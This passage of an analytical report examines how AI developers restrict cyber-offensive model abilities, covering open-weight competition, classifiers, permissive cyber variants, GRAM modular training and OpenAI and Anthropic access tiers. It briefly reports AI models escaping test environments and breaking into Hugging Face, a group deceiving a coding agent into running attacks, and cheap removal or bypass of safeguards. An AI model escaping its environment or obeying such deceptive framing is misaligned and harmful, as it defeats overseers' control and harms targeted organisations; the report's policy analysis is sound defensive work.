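A shorter lag cuts the useful part of the buffer by a larger percentage than the buffer itself, because finding a flaw does not protect anyone until users have installed the repair. If writing a repair and getting it installed takes two months, a seven-month buffer gives defenders five months to find flaws that they can still fix in time, and a four-month buffer gives them two. Shortening the buffer by 43% therefore cuts the useful time by 60%. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, in which case quicker repair would help more than a longer restriction.

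The argument is also hard to reconcile with a strictly equal limit. AISI describes preparation time as a period for defenders who have access to the best closed models. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, a browser maker cannot use it to search its own code, and learns about hidden flaws only when an open-weight model can find them. The preparation time is of little use unless companies like that are exempt from the limit.

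But many organisations can prepare without the model. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing updates regularly, controlling who can log in, configuring systems securely and keeping good records of activity. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords. A small firm with years of neglected updates may gain more from a few months' warning than from access to a frontier model. A body such as AISI can give everyone that warning equally by testing the model and publishing the results.

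A very short delay achieves much less. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test it and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Anthropic's simulated tests of the published model, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Two weeks is also too short for most organisations to fix much of their software.

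Restricting access might lengthen the buffer as well as make use of it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models, they have fewer answers to copy from a model that few people can use. The effect may be limited, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had never released that model to the public. However, Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.3 on the answers of other American models that were easier to access.

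### Do the limits bind only defenders?

Many cybersecurity defenders complain that equal limits restrict honest people but not criminals. A security tester who follows the rules accepts a closed model's refusal, while a criminal downloads an open-weight model. Z.ai made a version of this argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and small security teams rather than stay under the control of a few closed-model companies. Z.ai gains customers if people agree, but the complaint could still be right.

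The safeguards on open-weight models offer little reassurance. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. Stronger safeguards would not help much, because users who host a model themselves can get around them, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. MAIAM cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model, for less than $200 in computing costs.

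Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. At low prices, an attacker can make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of the testers' ten attempts on that network. This is weak evidence of its true success rate, but if that rate were one in ten, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give a 90% chance.

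Repetition has limits, though. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and the simulation did not penalise this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Trying again also helps little when a task is beyond the model's ability. Against Chrome's V8 engine, an attacker with Kimi K3 might have made hundreds of attempts without a complete exploit, while the best closed models succeeded on about half the tasks. The best reply to the complaint is that the remaining gap is widest on the hardest targets, including a browser that billions of people use.

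Attackers have also used closed models when they could. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group deceived Anthropic's coding agent into treating the work as defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as the first public case of its kind. It suggests that limits on closed models would have hindered this group somewhat, although the open-weight alternatives at the time were weaker than those of late 2026. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran as a service.

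Defenders can download open-weight models too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 may help them. That could be a real gain for a small team with nothing else. But some organisations will not want to test a power station's software with a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. It also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that was competitive on price and performance. Strict limits on American models may therefore push American defenders towards the Chinese models the committee warned about.

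By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as evidence against banning open-weight models. It is also some evidence against the fear behind the original restriction, since a model with similar exploit-writing ability was by then available to anyone. But a month is a short time in which to link an attack to a model. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the 2025 spying campaign after detecting it, even with its own records to work from. When attackers run a model on their own machines, investigators may never learn which one they used.

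An equal limit is most useful for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have, and a developer should relax it as those models catch up. By Z.ai's figures, its open-weight GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws in August, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark. Limiting closed models' ability to find flaws would now burden defenders and do very little to stop attackers, who could use GLM-5.3 instead. Mythos 5 was still well ahead at writing exploits, so a limit on that ability could keep the advantage from attackers for some months. The limit would also affect penetration testers who need exploits for their work, unless the developer can give the ability to them alone.

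## How can one system give different users different abilities?

A developer can give penetration testers an ability the public lacks by changing the checks around a model or the model itself. Changing the checks takes little time and few resources, but the ability stays inside the model that everybody uses. Researchers are therefore trying to build models that hold a dangerous ability in a part the developer can switch off.

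### Switching off classifiers for approved accounts

Anthropic can offer one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the classifiers run separately from it. The company can switch them off for one customer and leave them on for another without retraining the model. It can also do this one subject at a time. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to switch off the biology and chemistry classifiers for a small group of life scientists, who would still get no help with hacking.

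When the classifiers pass a request from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tells the user. Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The method works only while the older model is too weak to do much harm. When Fable 5 becomes the older model, Anthropic will have to keep classifiers on it or find another fallback.

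Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 for most users, because the classifiers flag nothing in their sessions. A biologist loses a lot of capability, because most of their questions go to Opus 4.8 instead. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gives weaker answers about building cutting-edge AI, so a model's developer can reduce the quality of an answer as well as block it.

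People can defeat classifiers, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely. It aims to make the attempts take enough time and effort that it can detect them. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. But anyone who gets past them can use the same ability as approved defenders, because Anthropic never removed it from the model.

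### Training a variant to refuse less

Even without the classifiers, a model may still refuse a penetration tester's requests, because models also learn during training to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that separates these two causes of refusal. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. The test measured how often models responded to requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login.

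| Model and setting | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with the usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers removed for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous cybersecurity variant | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new variant | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference here, so nearly all the refusals came from the general model's own training. The 2.0% figure doesn't reflect everyday defensive work well, because OpenAI chose riskier requests. OpenAI still recommends GPT-5.6 Sol without classifiers to most defenders, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. In one published example, the user asked for a program to decrypt the cookies that Chrome stores on a Mac, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. A thief trying to take over somebody's accounts might ask for the same program.

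A developer makes such a variant by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 to refuse legitimate security work less often and to handle some advanced defensive tasks. It followed in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it designed mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to beat the general model on every test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for skill as well, particularly at finding unknown flaws and building exploits.

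The extra training had mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. It also did worse on ExploitBench, the harder test using Chrome's V8 engine, although the gap shrank when OpenAI allowed both models twice as many steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, evidently has much of the skill already, and the variant's main advantage is that it refuses fewer requests to use it. This helps defenders, but only refusals and classifiers prevent people from using the same dangerous ability in the public model.

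Variants take more work than adjustable classifiers, since the developer has to train, test and run another model each time the general one improves. OpenAI announced four variants between April and November 2026. The latest, GPT-6 Cyber, is built on GPT-6 Astra (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, so fine-tuning can add limits as well as remove them. For example, a bank's tester could tell the model to attack only the bank's test servers. This training helps keep the model from straying onto other systems, but it doesn't stop a user who lies about owning the target.

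### Wybitul's proposal for modules inside a model

If a public model never learns virology, no user can unlock that knowledge. The most reliable way to ensure this is data filtering, which removes virology texts from the training data before training starts. But approved virologists then need a second model and approved security researchers need a third, each requiring its own full training run. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich rejects this approach as impractical because a developer might need dozens of versions.

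Unlearning is a cheaper method. The developer trains one model on everything and then adjusts it to suppress its knowledge of a subject. But many unlearning methods hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and a little further training can bring it back.

Wybitul suggests putting a single model's knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own small module. Experts would first sort the subject into risk categories. For example, they might divide work with a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using special equipment, then rate each part by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that honest researchers also need.

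The developer would then use unlearning to suppress the sensitive subjects in an existing model. Next, it would train a new model to imitate the result, a process called distillation, and give the new model one small module for each category.

The second stage uses gradient routing. During training, a program calculates how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. These changes, called gradients, normally affect the whole model. With gradient routing, gradients from virology texts change only the virology module, so the rest of the model learns nothing from those texts. The model also learns to use the module only when writing about virology.

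Suppose somebody asks which parts of a virus are recognised by human antibodies. The model starts to answer and activates its virology module. A separate program detects the activation and looks up the user in the developer's records. If the user holds the required certificate, the model continues. If not, the program stops it and can show the user which check they would have to pass. In doubtful cases, the developer could let the model finish, then log the answer and review it before releasing it.

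The module would work as both a detector and a store of knowledge. A user who kept it inactive would escape detection but also lose the virology. An external classifier doesn't have this advantage, and it is often less capable than the model it checks because it must work quickly. The method was entirely theoretical when Wybitul proposed it in 2025.

### How GRAM trains removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built and tested a related method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Most of the team work at the company AE Studio. Two are at Anthropic, including Alex Cloud, who introduced gradient routing in 2024 with Wybitul and three others.

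GRAM needs no unlearning, because the modules are in the model from the start of training. It also needs no program to watch for their activation, since the developer decides which modules are on before the user sends a request. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of parameters that transforms its input, x. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a smaller module beside it for each sensitive subject:

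output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. The core is always on. An approved virologist would get the model with m = 1 for virology and m = 0 for the other subjects.

A rule decides which parts learn from each batch of training text:

- If the text is about a sensitive subject, the core and the matching module both process it. The module always learns from it, and the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
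- If the text is general, the core always learns from it. Some of the time (a fifth in the main experiment), a randomly chosen module is on as well and also learns, so that the core works properly whether modules are on or off.

How much the core learns from sensitive text is a compromise. The separation is cleanest if it learns nothing, but the model is then worse at everything. If the core always learns from this text, the model improves, but much of the sensitive knowledge ends up in the core, where nobody can switch it off.

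### What the GRAM experiments found

Roland and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text on a subject and converted the result into a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model matches an ordinary one trained on everything, and 0.6 means it matches the ordinary model 60% of the way through training.

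The first experiment used small models, of about 26 million parameters, and two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers treated four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, as if they were dangerous. They compared GRAM with data filtering, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and two forms of model branching. In branching, the developer trains a base model without the sensitive topics, then adds each one by fine-tuning either a full copy of the model or a small attachment called an adapter. In the last test, the researchers briefly retrained each model on the removed topics to see how much of its ability on them returned.

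| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining | Training cost | Full models to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 5 | 5 |
| Branching, adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1 | 5 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 | about 1 | 5 |

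A good method scores high on the general and kept topics and low on the removed ones. Training costs are relative to training one ordinary model and cover five versions: one with no sensitive topic and four with one each. GRAM came very close to data filtering at a fifth of the training cost. Unlearning looked acceptable until retraining restored nearly everything it had removed. Branching removed the topics more thoroughly but lost more general ability.

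Even with data filtering, the ratio was 0.78 on topics the model had never read about, because the model had learned English and storytelling from the other stories. Readers therefore can't conclude from a low ratio that the model knows nothing about a subject, or from a high one that it could do anything dangerous.

The second experiment used realistic subjects and models of 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The four sensitive subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that represented a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched data filtering, and so did adapters, which no longer lost much general ability. With its virology module on, GRAM reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. The researchers could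 also turn a module on by degrees, which gradually raised the model's performance on that subject without affecting its performance on general text.

GRAM did better than adapters when users needed several subjects at once. Its performance held up with all four modules on, while adapters generally got worse when combined. One GRAM training run covers all 16 on-off combinations of the four modules, so a laboratory approved for both virology and nuclear physics wouldn't need its own model. Data filtering would need 16 training runs to cover the same combinations.

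GRAM also worked better with incomplete labels. Every method relies on labels that show which training texts are about virology, but no developer can label a large part of the web perfectly. When the researchers removed half the labels in tests on 400-million-parameter models, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. With the other methods, the models learned unlabelled virology as general text. In GRAM, a module that had begun to specialise in virology seems to have absorbed much of the unlabelled virology too, although the researchers have not confirmed this explanation.

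To see whether the method would work in larger models, the researchers trained seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, their performance on the removed subjects fell further behind and retraining recovered less of it, while general performance stayed close to normal. They suspect that a small model's skill with virology papers is mostly general English, and that a larger model gains more from the specialist texts. The trend is encouraging, but the 2-billion and 5-billion sizes had only one run each, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's score on the kept subject unusually high at 5 billion parameters.

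Frontier models are far larger, and GRAM would pose practical problems for developers that a classifier does not. A developer must choose the sensitive subjects before an expensive training run, whereas it can change a classifier in days. The four modules together add 40% to the parameters in the blocks they sit beside, although each adds 10% when it is on. Developers also train their models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would remain after this training.

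Retraining matters most when people can download a model. A developer could delete GRAM's dangerous modules before publishing the weights. But the retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject. With much more data or computing power, an attacker could probably recover some of the dangerous knowledge, even from a model trained on filtered data.

### Why exploit-writing is hard to separate from programming

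The GRAM experiments don't show that a developer can remove a model's ability to write exploits. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody tested whether it also made the model worse at attacking software. One sentence the researchers used to illustrate the effect was about tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying its input, which has little to do with breaking into a browser.

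Their success with Lisp is only slightly more relevant. Lisp looks different from most other programming languages, so a program can easily separate it from other code. Exploits are harder to separate because people write them in the same languages as ordinary software, and a file that triggers a bug may be an attack or a programmer's test that the bug is fixed.

A flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8 shows how much programming and exploit-writing skills overlap. The part of V8 that translates web code into faster instructions wrongly skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers. This could produce a number far larger than expected, which an attacker could use to read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. A person or model has to understand how V8 translates code, stores numbers and protects memory to see the danger, and an engineer needs the same knowledge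 to repair the flaw. Leaving all of that knowledge in the model's core would leave much of the exploit-writing ability there too, but moving it into a restricted module would make the public model worse at programming.

Virology may be easier to separate, because it has more specialised facts and vocabulary. When Roland and colleagues switched off the virology module, the model's predictions got worse mainly on technical terms and hardly at all on ordinary words. But some biological abilities seem to draw on general reasoning. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but found that they did this better than models built for work on proteins. Removing virology papers might weaken an ability like that without eliminating it.

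Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Exploit-writing and programming probably overlap this much. For now, a developer that wants its public model to program well has to leave most of the dangerous skill in it, rely on classifiers and trained refusals, and control which accounts are exempt from them.

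## How do OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets their cyber models?

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was verifying thousands of defenders, while Anthropic invited a few dozen organisations. By December, both companies took applications from individuals and organisations, sorted approved users into levels and limited the most dangerous abilities to a small group. OpenAI had added stricter levels at the top of its programme, while Anthropic had added levels that were easier to enter.

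### How OpenAI added stricter levels

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work alone for hours or days. OpenAI warned that its new classifiers might interfere with security professionals' work while it was adjusting them, and it intended the programme to reduce that interference for trusted users. From the start, researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a second, invitation-only programme.

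In April, OpenAI expanded the outer group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The inner group got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine compiled software without the source code, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named seventeen companies that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI said that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

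OpenAI gave fewer people access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios reported that in May OpenAI opened it only to vetted defenders, as a limited preview. In June OpenAI updated the model to be "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The newsletter CyberMaterial reported that the new version went at first to only about 30 companies in a partner programme. OpenAI was choosing the recipients of its strongest cybersecurity model one by one, two months after objecting to central decisions about who may defend themselves. A much larger group of verified users could use GPT-5.5, a general model, with fewer refusals.

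In August OpenAI turned this division into two named levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with the classifiers switched off, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trains specially for security work. Blue also answered a recent complaint that safeguards had stopped staff from using frontier models to respond when OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said that Blue closed this gap. He added that safeguards inside a model are no substitute for controlling what an AI agent can reach on a company's network.

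GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, added a level above Red. OpenAI gave it first to a select group of Red customers and said the rest would get it later. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework, after rating GPT-5.6-Cyber High. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The Linux comparison slightly exaggerates the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model. On the ExploitGym benchmark, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its specialised predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

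Even approved customers get a model with limits. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious about what its users intend, after a summer in which AI models escaped from their test environments (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*).

OpenAI has tended to give access to a small group first and widen it later. All Red organisations can now use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which writes exploits better than the model that about 30 partners had in June. If OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber, there will always be a strictest level, but it will apply to a newer model each time.

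### What Daybreak Blue and Red unlock

OpenAI now sets different safeguards for each combination of model and level.

| Level | Who may apply | General models with fewer refusals | Specialised models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | None | Reviewing and repairing code, planning defences |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, sorting reported flaws, checking repairs |
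| Daybreak Red | Organisations | The Blue models plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Penetration testing, exploit development, controlled research |
| Red with separate approval | Red organisations | As for Red | GPT-6 Cyber as well | As for Red |

In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few may hold Red as an exception.

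Blue also no longer covers OpenAI's newest models for people who work alone. In August it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model. As of December, a Blue user who works alone gets the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6 Astra and on every model in the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 series. OpenAI said earlier in the autumn that it was working to reduce refusals for Blue customers who use Astra. It has since done so, but only for people whose employer also has Red approval. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still be unable to use OpenAI's best model for much security work.

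An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for a plan and protect the account with a physical security key, then verify their identity. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, and an outside company, Persona, verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks" and decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Passing the checks for Blue does not count as approval for Red.

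Once an organization is approved, an administrator must choose which employees or software projects may use the new settings. For example, a bank could give Red to its five penetration testers and leave its other programmers under the standard safeguards. In Codex, OpenAI's programming app, the employee must also switch Daybreak on before making a request.

At every level, users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's policy forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what an authorisation allows. For example, a tester whose client has agreed to an attack on its website may not also attack the client's payroll system.

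### How Anthropic moved from invitations to applications

Anthropic ran two separate schemes for the first six months. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations that Anthropic had chosen. The original Cyber Verification Program let security professionals apply for looser safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

Anthropic's original programme had a single level of access. It unblocked high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting software flaws, but not ransomware and other prohibited work, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A penetration tester could therefore apply to use Opus with fewer cyber restrictions, but could not get access to Mythos by applying.

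In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. The new members included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. Anthropic still considered its safeguards too weak for a general release. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it planned to invite more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next. It also planned to offer Mythos-class models through the verification programme for specific defensive tasks.

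Anthropic carried out that plan on 6 October by merging the two schemes under the name Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos, but Anthropic's classifiers allow different work in each. The second tier's name refers to red teams, which are groups that attack an organisation with permission to test its defences.

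| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, building detection tools, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and people who hunt flaws for rewards | Organisations: testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
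| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

These rules come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Some activities stay forbidden in every tier:

- destroying data or devices on a mass scale
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
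- extortion
- interference in elections
- any request in which the user states a malicious intent

So a tester with Specialized Access may look for a way into a power grid's control system, but may not use the model to cause a blackout. The last item on the list will catch only criminals careless enough to state their intent.

The user limits are strict. In Anthropic's console for programmers, every administrator of the organisation's account takes up one of the 75 or 25 places. If the total exceeds the limit, the whole organisation loses access until it removes somebody. A testing firm with several hundred staff therefore has to decide who most needs the model. The limit restricts how many people could misuse the exemption or lose control of an account, but not how much work one person can do with a team of AI agents.

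In October, reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than two weeks because demand was high. An organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower tier gets the lower tier while it waits.

Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the Specialized tier, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). New applicants must show that they have authority to attack critical systems and describe the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews their applications with the US government. Running a power station does not qualify an applicant by itself. Some of the original members were chosen on a different basis, because they maintain important software, so an early invitation may still help an organization more than a good application.

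### Which programme reaches more defenders?

In September, OpenAI said that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Anthropic's Glasswing had about 200 members before the merger. However, the Daybreak figure includes every level of the programme, including Blue, while Glasswing was Anthropic's most restricted group. The comparison also leaves out everyone in the original verification programme. A fair comparison would need the number of people at each level of access.

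Since the spring, the two companies have nearly swapped positions on people who work alone. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Claude Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards, while one with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue has to fall back on GPT-6 Sol or an older model to get fewer refusals. But Anthropic allows this researcher a narrower range of work than its Red Team customers, and doesn't allow exploit development. Mythos also costs extra on the cheapest paid plan. Neither company now lets individuals apply for the level meant for writing exploits, so even an excellent freelance penetration tester has to form or join a company first.

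Penetration-testing firms face another obstacle, because both programmes cover only an organisation's own work by default. A bank's in-house tester needs only the bank's approval, but a firm that tests other organisations' systems needs a second approval from Anthropic for each service it sells. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff use the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but not yet for products that let customers write their own requests.

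OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak use and directs companies with outside customers to a partner programme. These rules keep approved firms from reselling their exemption to unvetted customers. They also make small organisations, which are more likely to hire outside testers than employ their own, depend on their supplier having the extra approval.

Both companies have started to help defenders who may never be approved for the model or be able to pay for it. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, starting in the United States. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes training for the people who protect state and local governments and water systems. Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that sends engineers to infrastructure operators and a free scanning service for open-source projects, which can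 benefit unpaid maintainers who don't have the model.

### How much do the rules leave to staff?

In April OpenAI proposed clear criteria and automated checks, and it has come closest to these with individuals, who can see on a checklist which requirements they have met. Completing the checklist does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says it also considers the risks, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A company that protects thousands of customers would do well on that last factor. It is harder to guess how OpenAI would rate the only security employee at a small hospital, who protects one organisation but may need the help more.

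Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access let a firm judge in advance whether it is worth applying, which OpenAI's general factors do not. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from four kinds of applicant: in-house teams, established testing firms, smaller firms and government teams. An established firm, for instance, can rely on a recognised testing accreditation. But Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval, and it keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

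Staff have the most discretion over access where the model can do the most harm. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which suggests a fairly routine check. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it studies each organisation in depth. OpenAI has one set of rules for entering Red and then selects some of those customers for GPT-6 Cyber. This discretion is reasonable because a mistake at this level does more harm, and there are few enough applicants to review individually. But it also means that outsiders can predict decisions least where access is most valuable, and a company could favour large customers there without anyone being able to tell. OpenAI does say that buying its services cannot guarantee a place in Daybreak.

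Google, another large developer, received access through such a scheme as an early member of Glasswing. In April 2025 it also offered its own cybersecurity model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations, professionals and charities for research. That offer covered one experimental model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use their programmes to decide how their main commercial models respond to security professionals.

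## What can an identity check prove?

A passport shows who an applicant is. OpenAI and Anthropic also need to know where applicants work, whether they have permission to attack the systems they plan to test, and whether they mean well. Each of these points needs its own evidence, because an applicant can be truthful about one and lie about another.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Usual evidence | What can still be wrong |
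|---|---|---|
| A real person is applying | A live selfie | The person may be acting for somebody else |
| It is the person named | A government photo ID that matches the selfie | The document may be a good forgery |
| The person works where they say | Business registration, a work email address, professional certificates, public credit for finding flaws | The company may be a front, or the person may have left |
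| The system's owner has permitted the work | Written permission from the owner | The permission may be forged, or the tester may go beyond it |
| The intent is good | Past conduct | A clean record may only mean that nobody caught the person |

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical document and rejects photocopies, scans and screenshots. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, which links the document to someone present at the time. A thief with a stolen passport then has to look like its photograph or fake the selfie convincingly.

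Somebody who applies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The number shows that the organisation exists, but not that the applicant works there. Anthropic also asks for an email address at the organisation's own domain, if it has one, which is better evidence that they do.

### Anthropic's evidence list for red teams

Anthropic asks for more from organisations that want Red Team Access, and the evidence depends on the kind of applicant.

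| Applicant | Evidence about the organisation | Evidence of skill | Evidence of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Proof of a security programme, such as a recognised security certificate, plus the team's name, leader and size | Testers' certificates, public research or a redacted test report | A confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance |
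| Government team | The team's name, leader and size | Same as for an in-house team | Same as for an in-house team |
| Established testing firm | One item in the firm's name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw | The same item | None listed |
| Smaller testing firm | Registration at least one year old and public information about its services | At least two testers with certificates | A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |

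Most of this evidence shows whether the organisation is real and its staff are competent. Competence is a weak sign of good intent, since the most dangerous attackers are competent too. A public credit for finding a flaw is a little more informative, because it usually means the finder reported the flaw when they could have kept or sold it, though an attacker can report one flaw and keep another.

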